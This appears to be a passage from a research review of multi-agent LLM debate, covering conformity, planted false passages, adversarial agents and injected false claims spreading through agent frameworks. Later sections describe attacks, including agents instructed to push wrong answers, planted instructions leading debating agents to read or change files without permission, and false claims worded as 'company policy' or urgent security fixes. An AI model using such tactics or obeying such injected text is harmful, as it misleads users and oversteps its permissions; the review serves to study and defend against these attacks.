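They also argue that debating groups discard right answers. On up to 32.3% of questions, the vote was wrong even though at least one of the ten agents had the right answer at the end. This is weak evidence against debate, because ten agents guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 94% of the time. On GSM-Hard, Qwen and Llama groups also outvoted right answers more often without debate than with it. A clearer harm is that debate eliminated some right answers altogether, so no later check that chooses among the agents' answers could recover them. By the last round, at least one Qwen agent had the right answer on 64.5% of GSM-Hard problems with debate and on 70.3% without it.

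Wynn and colleagues tested groups of three agents, many of which mixed different models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B). They compared the vote after debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The largest loss was 12 points on MMLU, for a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. Some groups improved, including the one with an agent of each model, whose accuracy on MMLU rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

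In Wynn and colleagues' debates, agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Prompts that promised a reward for correct answers did not reliably reduce these changes. The study did not include agents who answered again alone, so some of the losses may have come from answering again rather than from debate.

### Seven judges and 600 programs

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) studied how debate affects disagreement. Seven models from seven companies judged whether each of 600 short programs was correct, first alone and then over three rounds of debate. During the debate, they saw each peer's verdict and up to 400 characters of its reasons, without names. Shu determined the correct verdicts by running every program through a full set of tests. The table covers the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round.

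| Round | Unanimous votes | Votes of 4 to 3 | Individual verdicts changed | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

The judges converged almost entirely in the first round, and their accuracy hardly changed. In that round, 96.3% of the judges' changes were towards the verdict most of their peers gave. This looks like persuasion, so Shu repeated the first round with parts of the debate removed. The next table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

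| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous votes | Share of the rise under full debate |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| No peers, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% | 80% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 92% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Having agents answer again alone produced four fifths of the rise in unanimity. Seeing their peers' reasons as well as their verdicts added only 4.3 points over seeing the verdicts without reasons (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). One likely explanation is that these programs were fairly easy to judge, so a second look often corrected a careless first verdict.

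Peers still influenced which way judges changed their verdicts. The random verdicts were completely unsupported, since they had no connection to the program and came with template sentences, such as one saying that the logic appeared correct. Yet 89.5% of the changes in that condition went towards the random majority. In one real debate, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers" had called the program correct.

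Some models changed their verdicts much more often than others. After seeing real peers, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 26.1%. The ranking was almost identical when the models saw random verdicts instead. It may partly reflect how unstable each model is when it judges again, as with Hao's agents.

The results cover only the easier half of the programs. Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge failed to give a readable verdict, which left 323 of the 600 after one round and 291 after three. Before debate, the judges split 4 to 3 on 31.1% of the programs dropped in the first round, compared with 3.7% of those that remained, and the majority was right on 70.8% of the dropped programs, compared with 92.0% of the rest. Comparing the first votes on all 600 programs with later votes on only the remaining ones would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity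 by about 13 points.

Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 first-round losses. The pattern is the same without it, but only 298 programs then have complete records, so the other judges must also have failed on many programs. Repeating the first round twice gave similar results, as did a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems. In that test, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

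### Why unanimous errors are hard to catch

Before debate, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no judge dissented on any of those.

This matters if a developer wants to add a check later. Suppose the developer replaces one judge's vote with the result of an automatic test. Like a single flip, this can change the outcome of a seven-judge vote only at 4 to 3. The average effect on accuracy is

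(share of votes that are 4 to 3) × (share of those corrected − share of those spoiled).

The first vote was 4 to 3 on 16.3% of the 600 programs. Replacing a vote improved accuracy on those programs by 5.8 points on average, so the overall gain was about 0.163 × 5.8, or 0.95 points, though the confidence interval includes zero. If no votes are 4 to 3, the gain is zero however good the test is.

Shu replaced one judge at a time with a test that ran each program on a fifth of the full test set. Doing this for each of the seven judges on 291 programs gave 2,037 trials per round. Before debate, the replacement changed the outcome in eight trials, which involved two programs, and every change was a correction. After each round of debate, it changed no outcomes.

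The immediate harm was small, because debate itself corrected two programs and introduced no errors. This raised accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 0.39 for the replaced vote. The more serious concern is that disagreement no longer shows which verdicts are doubtful.

Dissent before debate was a weak warning of error. The panel had disagreed before debate on two thirds of the verdicts it got wrong, but also on 60% of all its verdicts. Split votes were wrong 9.1% of the time and unanimous ones 7.0%. Very close votes were a better warning, since across all 600 programs the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4 to 3 votes and 85.5% of the rest. Debate removed this warning from the programs Shu could follow, and most of the very close votes were on programs that dropped out.

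A check that could overrule the whole panel might still catch a unanimous error, but the votes would not show where to use it. When Shu let the test overrule only 4 to 3 votes before debate, it corrected the verdicts on two programs and spoiled none. When it could overrule any verdict after debate, it changed three, only one of them correctly. These numbers are tiny, but they illustrate why it helps to know which verdicts are doubtful when the check is imperfect. Running the check before debate avoids the problem, and a later section covers this defence.

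### When an agent's answer is fixed

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied how peers change an agent's answer. The researchers wrote or collected 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. Three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B debated each question for three rounds. In the reflection control, the agents received the same messages with the peers' responses removed.

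The researchers forced agents to answer after reading the round's message but before writing any reasoning, then compared this answer with the one the agent gave after reasoning. The table covers only cases in which the agent changed its previous answer.

| Model | New answer already fixed, debate | New answer already fixed, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
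| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer after debate, it was already giving the new answer before it wrote any reasoning. The reasoning that followed probably justified an answer the agent had already chosen, even if it reads like a careful comparison of the peers' arguments. A transcript is therefore poor evidence of why an agent changed its answer.

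An agent that changes its answer early may be right to do so, because it has already read its peers' reasons and those may be sound. Some of the difference between debate and reflection is also expected, because a debating agent can adopt an answer that a peer has given, while an agent alone has to work out a new one.

Batra and colleagues tested whether replacing the agent's reasoning with any other text would produce the same pattern. With Qwen, neutral filler left a gap of 47 points between debate and reflection, while reasoning about a different question reduced it to 4.6. They conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect, but the gap closed mainly because the reflection figure rose to 48.0%, while the debate figure fell only to 52.6%. The unrelated reasoning seems to have done more to make agents working alone give up their previous answers than to reduce the influence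 of peers.

### Reasons, bare answers and the apparent source

Batra and colleagues also measured the odds that an agent would choose a disagreeing peer's answer over its own previous one. With Qwen, seeing only the peers' final answers multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and seeing only their reasons multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasons accounted for 69% of the combined effect for Qwen and 60% for Gemma.

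Shu's finding that reasons added little to bare verdicts seems to conflict with this, but reasoning usually reveals its conclusion, so removing the final line doesn't remove the peer's answer. Shu's judges also saw short excerpts and chose between only two verdicts. Bare verdicts already made nine in ten votes unanimous, which left little for reasons to add.

Peers' reasons can mislead agents as easily as help them. In 487 cases in Hao's experiment, an agent kept its answer both when it tried again alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the peers' reasons. Of these switches, 146 were helpful and 166 were harmful.

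Hao and colleagues then tested how a single scripted peer's reasons affected its influence, using cases they had chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reasons, 78.2% when it gave generic text that didn't address the problem, and 87.0% when it gave plausible but wrong reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%, so generic text made the peer less persuasive than giving no reasons, while plausible but wrong reasoning nearly doubled its success.

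An agent also gives more weight to text labelled as its own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's response appeared as the agent's previous one. The odds in favour of the peer's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference.

To compare the effects of credentials and track record, the researchers wrote single messages in the format of a debate and varied how the prompt described the peer. The prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change in the description multiplied the odds of choosing the peer's answer.

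| Change in description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor, record unknown | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong record, ordinary person | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Track record mattered more than credentials for all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. But the records were only claims in the prompt, with no way to check them. An agent that falsely claimed a strong record would presumably gain the same influence, so this preference protects a group only if the records come from a reliable source.

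### More agreement on wrong answers

Debate slightly improved the accuracy of Batra's groups over a vote on their first answers, by 1.2 points for both Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Llama. But it also produced more unanimous errors than reflection, in which agents answer again alone. The rate was 3.1 points higher for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama (19.2% with debate, 11.8% with reflection).

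These comparisons cover only questions for which every agent's first and last answers were readable. Including the other questions would have made debate appear to gain about three points over the vote, because unreadable answers counted as wrong and were most common in the first round. Reflection also lowered accuracy for the Llama model that Wynn's groups used, so answering again alone may explain some of the losses that Wynn and colleagues attribute to debate.

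Debate mostly reinforced the initial majority's answer. When a group started with a 2 to 1 split and became unanimous, it settled on that answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, all three Qwen agents ended on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate and 54% after reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%.

Longer debates made this more extreme. On questions that had initially divided the agents, 94% to 99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of reflection. The effective number of votes fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 for three debating agents, but stayed between 1.70 and 2.10 for agents working alone. Agreement among the three debaters was therefore worth little more than one agent's opinion. Some of the disagreement that remained after reflection was random variation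 between repeated answers, so keeping more disagreement doesn't make reflection the better procedure.

Shu's judges converged far more than this without peers. After a second look, the number of unanimous votes rose by a net 113, or 71% of the 159 programs whose first votes were split. Shu ran the judges at a temperature of 0, which keeps random variation low, while Batra's agents ran at 1.0. Shu's prompt also asked for a careful second look, and the judges had only two possible verdicts. The share of a group's convergence that is due to peers depends heavily on such choices, so a developer would need to run the control on their own system.

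### A study in which answers hardly moved

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. The agents were newer models: Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. Their last choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group.

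The agents' stated agreement changed much more than their choices. Qian told the agents to be friendly in some turns and hostile in others. The agents reported strong agreement with their peer in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. In another test, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose its peer's main conclusion. The peer changed its choice in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in debates without this instruction.

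The results conflict partly because Shu counts unanimous groups, while Qian counts agents that keep their answers. In the first round of Shu's debates, 88% of individual verdicts stayed the same, not far below Qian's figures, yet unanimity rose by 56 percentage points. A few switches can raise unanimity this much because a 6 to 1 vote becomes unanimous when the lone dissenter switches.

Qian's agents also often had little reason to switch, because without any instruction about tone they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. In two-agent debates, the breakdown by type of reply implies that agents switched in roughly 10% to 20% of the turns that followed a peer's disagreement. This is still below the 29.3% among Hao's stable agents, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

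The task probably matters as well, because a survey question about values has no right answer and a peer can't point out a factual mistake or a failed calculation. Arguments did somewhat affect how fully agents endorsed their own reasoning. After a peer disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its earlier position fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, usually without the model changing its choice. Inkling's rating rarely changed.

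Newer models may also be harder to persuade, but Qian's experiment can't show this because both its task and its models differ from those in the other studies. A debate among the same models on factual questions would separate the effect of the task from that of the models. Qian also had no reflection control, but with so few changes overall, neither peers nor repeated answering can have changed many of the agents' choices.

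## Live debates in which one agent holds or pushes a false claim

In most of the debates described so far, wrong answers came from the agents' own mistakes. To test resistance to an unsupported claim directly, researchers plant one. They can give a false text to an honest agent, as if it had retrieved a bad web page. The agent may believe the text, repeat it and later drop it. Researchers can also simulate an agent controlled by an attacker by instructing it to argue for a wrong answer and never give way. A group that does well in one of these tests can still do badly in the other.

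### False passages and a single reader

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) studied honest agents. They took 1,142 questions from three benchmarks: WinoGrande (choosing which of two words fits a gap), ETHICS (judging whether most people would find an action ethical) and Complex Web Questions (CWQ, factual questions that take several steps to answer). For each question, a language model wrote a plain false statement and rewrote it in eight styles: clickbait, hoax, rumour, satire, propaganda, framing, conspiracy theory and a free rewrite. The dataset, MINT, contains 10,278 passages.

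The researchers first gave the passages to single agents running Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Extra text alone doesn't explain the loss, because irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points in all but one case. The exception was an irrelevant false passage that lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on ETHICS by 19 points. True passages about the question raised accuracy.

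Style made little difference to how often agents were wrong. If an agent were wrong half the time after reading the plain statement, the estimated effects of the eight styles would put its error rate between 40% and 56%, so no style did much more harm than the plain statement and some did less. Flaws in the rewriting may hide part of the effect. Annotators checked 385 passages and judged, by majority vote, that 76% kept the false fact and 79% matched the intended style. A style that was more convincing but lost the false fact more often could look average.

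The style test also involved only a lone reader. All the main debates used the plain statement, which the agents argued for in their own words. So the result doesn't show whether forceful language helps one agent persuade another, an effect that Agarwal and Khanna tried to measure with their override rate.

Many of the passages were too weak to mislead anyone. One question was which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). Its plain false passage was only a remark that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which confuses travellers about the codes. For the debates, Becker and colleagues kept only questions whose passage, according to two judge models, pointed to a wrong answer, which left 98 from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. The debates therefore test resistance to unusually effective passages. On ETHICS, the selected passages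 lowered a single agent's score by 57 to 81 points, compared with 14 to 27 for the rest.

### Debate against an exposure-matched vote

In each debate, three copies of one model spoke in a fixed order for three turns and then voted, with up to two more turns to break a tie. The researchers gave the false passage to none, one, two or all three of them, without any hint that it might be false. An agent that didn't receive the passage could see its content only in what the other agents wrote.

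Becker and colleagues compared the debate with an exposure-matched vote, in which three copies of the model answer alone and as many of them have read the false passage as in the debate. An ordinary independent vote would have an unfair advantage, because none of its voters would have read the passage. A single exposed agent would be too easy to beat, because a group has other members who can outvote an exposed one. The table shows how many points higher or lower the debate scored than the exposure-matched vote.

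| Model and benchmark | None exposed | One exposed | Two exposed | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CWQ | −2 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Llama, ETHICS | +1 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| Llama, WinoGrande | −2 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| GLM, CWQ | +2 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| GLM, ETHICS | −1 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| GLM, WinoGrande | +3 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| GPT-OSS, CWQ | +2 | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| GPT-OSS, ETHICS | +2 | −12 | +14 | +13 |
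| GPT-OSS, WinoGrande | +4 | −6 | +12 | +10 |

When only one agent had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on ETHICS it was worse for every model. Most of debate's losses were modest, and only Llama's on WinoGrande and GPT-OSS's on ETHICS remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate usually did better than the vote, by as much as 24 points. But when all three had read it, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen it.

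### How dilution makes a group look resistant

Llama's results on ETHICS show why debate looks better than it is when one agent has read the passage. A copy answering alone was right 88.6% of the time without the passage and 32.6% with it. A vote with one exposed agent is right if both of the others are right, or if one of them and the exposed agent are. With independent errors, the probability is

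0.886² + 2(0.886)(0.114)(0.326) ≈ 0.851.

The exposed agent is wrong on two thirds of the questions, yet the group is right on 85% of them. Nobody has corrected it, and the other two have simply outvoted it. Becker and colleagues call this dilution. With two exposed agents the same protection works in reverse, and the figure falls to

0.886(1 − 0.674²) + 0.114(0.326²) ≈ 0.496.

The next table compares these calculations with what happened. The last column is the average accuracy of the three agents when each answers alone.

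| Agents exposed | Vote, if errors were independent | Actual vote | Vote after debate | Average agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| One | 85.1% | 87.7% | 80.7% | 69.9% |
| Two | 49.6% | 35.1% | 56.1% | 51.3% |
| Three | 25.0% | 32.2% | 43.3% | 32.6% |

The actual votes are close to 88.6% or 32.6%, depending on which kind of agent is in the majority, as they would be if copies with the same information always gave the same answer. This is another case of the shared errors Kohli measured between models.

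In the second row, the debating group scored 80.7%, 7 points below the 87.7% from a matched vote among three agents that never spoke to each other. Discussion therefore removed some of the protection that dilution had already provided. The exposed agent alone would score 32.6%, so without the matched vote for comparison, the row would seem to favor debate.

The last column suggests why discussion hurts in one case and helps in the other. The majority decides a vote, but in a debate the minority can persuade some of the majority. If agents move towards each other without becoming more accurate on average, the group's accuracy moves towards that of the average agent. The average agent is less accurate than the vote when one agent is exposed, and more accurate when two are. This resembles Choi's model, in which debate makes agents agree without changing their average accuracy.

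Convergence can't explain why debate scored 59.0% with two exposed Llama agents on WinoGrande, below both the vote (66.1%) and the average agent (67.0%). It also can't explain the gains when all three agents had read the passage, because there was then no better-informed agent to move towards. The agents may have corrected each other from their own knowledge, but they also had several attempts at the question, while each voter had one, and there was no reflection control. The passage was also placed differently, in the role description for debaters and after the question for voters. The gain of up to 24 points therefore can't be attributed entirely to peers.

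Results for groups of five on WinoGrande are fairly consistent with this pattern. As the number of exposed Llama agents rose from zero to five, accuracy after a vote fell from 84.7% to 76.0%, 65.0%, 62.3%, 52.5% and 49.7%. The drop was only 2.7 points between two and three exposed agents, although a simple vote should lose the most accuracy there because exposed agents become the majority. At the same step, accuracy fell by less than two points for GPT-OSS but by 14 points for GLM.

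### How the false answer spreads

An exposed agent isn't especially persuasive. Becker and colleagues measured each agent's adoption rate, which is how often an unexposed agent that disagrees with it switches to its answer on the next turn. After the first turn, the rate was 10% to 32% for an exposed agent arguing for the wrong answer, compared with 26% to 71% for an unexposed agent in the same debates. Part of this gap arises because an unexposed agent that disagrees with its peers is usually right.

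The exposed agent has influence mainly because it disagrees so often. With GPT-OSS on WinoGrande, it disagreed with a given peer 71% of the time and converted that peer in 28% of those cases, so it had about a 20% chance of converting any one listener on the next turn. An unexposed agent converted 71% of the peers who disagreed with it, but peers disagreed with it only 7% of the time, so its chance was about 5%. Becker and colleagues report 0.39 conversions per debate for the exposed agent and 0.05 for the unexposed one. These counts overstate the difference per listener, because the exposed agent has two unexposed listeners and the unexposed agent has one.

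The exposed agent seemed to be much more persuasive when it spoke last. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. When it speaks last, its message is the most recent one as the next turn begins. But some of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. When the exposed agent opens the debate, its peers read its claim before giving their own first answers. Any peer it convinces at that point is never recorded as disagreeing, so the count covers only peers that have already rejected the claim once.

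The study's consensus rule gave the last speaker a more direct advantage by taking that agent's final answer as the group's. When only one agent had read the passage, consensus on ETHICS scored 15 to 20 points below the matched vote, while voting after debate scored 7 to 12 points below it. When all three had read it, consensus did about as well as voting or better. A developer who expects only an occasional misled agent should therefore prefer a vote, or at least not let one fixed speaker decide.

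True information spread more easily than false information in some of the tests. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. The gap was smaller on CWQ, where there was none with GLM. These results are closer to those of Hao's live debates, in which correct peers were more influential than wrong ones, than to those of the experiments with scripted peers.

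### A warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues also added a sentence to every agent's instructions. In it, they warned agents that any extra information might be unreliable and told them to check it against the task and their own knowledge. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When only one agent had read it, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS, on ETHICS. In the other cases, according to Becker and colleagues, the two agents that hadn't read the passage already decided the vote.

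The warning could also make agents distrust good information. When the passage was true or there was no passage, the warning changed accuracy under voting by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but each test covered fewer than 200 questions and could have missed a loss of a few points.

Adding a verifier, an extra model call that read the finished discussion and listed every claim the question didn't support, did worse. The agents saw the list before giving their final answers and voting. This changed 2% to 25% of the group's answers but never raised accuracy, and on ETHICS it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM.

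Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the list arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. The verifier's task may have been just as much of a problem. It had no source to check claims against, and the question may leave out true background facts as well as false ones, so a list of everything unsupported could cast doubt on good reasons as well as bad ones. The researchers didn't test an earlier verifier or one with reference documents, so the result is evidence against this design, not against checking in general.

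### Agents that argue for a wrong answer on purpose

An honest agent can give up a false claim. On ETHICS, the share of exposed agents with the wrong answer fell from 53–64% on the first turn to 31–47% on the third, depending on the model. An agent instructed to defend the claim won't give it up.

In an early test, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of three agents argued for a wrong answer through three rounds of debate, and the group then voted. The questions covered general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedMCQA) and law (Scalr). Accuracy fell by between 10% and almost 40% compared with debates among honest agents.

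Some of that fall requires no persuasion. If three honest agents are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions, with independent errors, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one of them instead always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time, a drop of 25.6 points.

The change from the group's first vote to its last measures persuasion better, because the adversary votes for the wrong answer in both. The table gives this change in points. The final column shows how much the other agents' agreement with the adversary changed, as a range over the four tests.

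| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr | Agreement with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 | −10.4 to −4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 | +27.5 to +40.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 | +32.9 to +42.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 | +17.7 to +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 | +9.8 to +23.4 |

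Four of the five models clearly moved towards the adversary. GPT-4o agents moved away from it on every test, though their vote became slightly less accurate on two of them. Making the adversary's arguments more persuasive lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about a further 7 points for both GPT models.

Debating for up to nine rounds didn't help the group recover, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer tended to keep it. Adding honest agents, up to a group of six, raised final accuracy, but accuracy still fell by about the same proportion from round to round. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that group size has a limited effect, which is true of persuasion, but the extra honest votes also diluted the adversary's vote.

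Two years later, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) reported much the same result in *When collaboration fails*. A single adversarial agent lowered group accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. More agents, more rounds and simple defensive prompts did not reliably protect the group. The second figure is more informative because it suggests that honest agents changed their minds and weren't just outvoted. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied groups in which one representative agent makes the final decision. Its accuracy fell as the number of adversaries grew, as its peers became more capable and as their arguments became longer.

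### When honest agents hold firm

Other experiments show much less persuasion. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for debate, three of five agents worked together to promote one wrong answer.

Under attack, the group gave wrong answers to 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without the attack. Yet only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it.

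A majority count would have failed whenever the three colluding agents kept to their answer. The group did better because an orchestrator, a separate component that is often another model call, read the final responses and wrote the answer. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the orchestrator's decision, not from peers being persuaded. The agents mainly ran on GPT-4o, which had resisted best in the 2024 study.

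Dilution protects a group's answers better than its actions. Liu and colleagues also planted instructions in the material that agents read, and debating groups were often more likely than a single agent to read or change files without permission. Only one agent in the group has to misuse a file for this to happen. If each of five agents had an independent 5% chance of misusing a file, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

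Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured how well honest agents kept their correct answers over five rounds of debate. Of the questions that every honest agent answered correctly at first, they counted those that at least one honest agent got wrong at the end. The adversary ran on the same model as the honest agents. In the last column, GPT-OSS-120B replaces one of the two honest agents.

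| Honest agents and test | No adversary | One adversary | One adversary, one honest GPT-OSS agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The adversary more than doubled Llama's losses but hardly affected GPT-4.1 on mathematics. GPT-4.1 was less resistant on science problems, so resistance depends on the task as well as the model. The first column includes three honest agents and the second only two, so the groups without an adversary had more chances to lose an answer. This makes the adversary look slightly less harmful than it was.

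Nilayam and colleagues interpret the last column as evidence that an honest agent from another model family protects the group. That may be true, but the figure includes the GPT-OSS agent's own answers, and that agent may simply be better at these problems. A comparison with an equally capable agent from the same family would show whether diversity itself helps. Adding an agent from another family is also risky because it may be adversarial. When the third member of a Llama group was an adversarial GPT-OSS agent, the honest agents' final accuracy on mathematics was 22%, compared with 42% for three honest Llamas.

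### Why a warning worked in one setting and not the other

Amayuelas and colleagues also warned agents that an adversary might try to persuade them. On TruthfulQA, the warning generally raised accuracy and reduced agreement with the adversary, but not for every model, and they judged it insufficient. Kraidia and colleagues likewise found simple prompts unreliable. These findings don't explain why a single sentence worked so much better in the MINT debates.

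One likely reason is that the MINT warning pointed to a particular piece of text. An exposed agent could set that passage aside and rely on its own knowledge, and agents without the passage were right 80% to 89% of the time on the two-option benchmarks. A warning about an adversary leaves agents to work out which peer is lying. If they can't, they can only become more suspicious of everyone, including a peer with a valid correction. An honest agent with a false passage can also act on the warning and stop repeating the claim, which an adversary won't do.

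The contrast between the two studies is smaller than it looks from their headline results. The warning in the MINT debates produced its largest gains when all three agents had read the false passage, so every agent had something specific to discount. Amayuelas and colleagues tested groups with one adversary among three agents. When only one of the three MINT agents had read the false passage, the warning gained at most 10 points and in several cases had no measurable effect. The studies also used different models and questions, and neither tested both warnings on the same group.

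## Recorded cases of false claims that grew in agent groups

Accuracy figures show how often a group accepts a planted claim, but not what happens to the claim as it passes between agents. Tracing a single claim through a group shows which agents repeat it and what later agents treat as evidence for it. The cases in this section come from laboratory transcripts and constructed scenarios rather than deployed systems.

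### An outdated notice that every agent repeated

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) constructed a scenario in which the first agent in a team received a plausible but out-of-date notice about moving to a new data source. The teams had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The researchers tested six common frameworks for building such teams, and counted an agent as having adopted the notice if its output repeated it or relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had.

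The claim appeared better supported as it passed from one agent to the next. In the MetaGPT framework, a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, an engineer writes the code, and a reviewer reads all three. If the notice gets into the requirements, the design can be based on those requirements and the code on that design. The reviewer then sees three documents that agree, although all of them depend on one notice that nobody checked.

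The experiment probably makes the agents look more gullible than they were. The notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. The LangChain reviewer saw only the earlier agents' output, so it had no newer information to show that the notice was out of date. The paper reports adoption curves instead of the agents' messages, so it doesn't show whether any reviewer raised a doubt that the others ignored.

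How far a false claim spread depended heavily on where it entered the group. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the workers, a claim planted with the coordinator spread to 100% of the team. The same claim planted with a worker reached 9.7% of the team in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the coordinator filtered claims coming from workers.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They cite the average number of rounds of contaminated work before a correction, which was 1.0 for corrections at step 2 and 3.9 for corrections at step 6. A late correction therefore leaves more to repair, but showing that agents also resist it more would require measuring how often early and late corrections succeed.

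Their mathematical model treats each repetition as a new chance to spread the claim. If k of an agent's peers have adopted it, the agent adopts it in the next round with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k,

where β is the chance that a single peer passes it on. For groups of five in which everyone reads everyone, they estimated β at 0.37. One peer then has a 37% chance of passing on the claim and four peers have an 84% chance, even if all four copied it from the same place. The estimate comes from agents repeating a random codeword, so it describes copying more than belief.

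They derive a warning rule from this model. A claim should grow when βρ is greater than δ, where δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim and ρ measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. The rule fails for one-way chains. Messages in a chain never return to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached about 92% of the agents in the researchers' chain.

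### The same claim in official wording

In a second set of tests, an outside attacker inserted one message containing a false claim into the team's work. When a task required the agents to load a data file from the web, for example, the attacker could try to change which source they used. The researchers compared three versions of the false claim: one stated plainly, one with phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", and one presented as an urgent security fix.

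The plain version rarely got into the final product, except on mathematics problems in MetaGPT, where it succeeded in 46.7% of runs. In five of the frameworks, the policy wording succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs and the security wording in 77% to 100%. CrewAI was more resistant, with rates of 32% to 52%, while LangGraph, which has a similar structure, almost always failed to keep the claim out. How a framework passes messages therefore seems to matter as much as which agents are connected.

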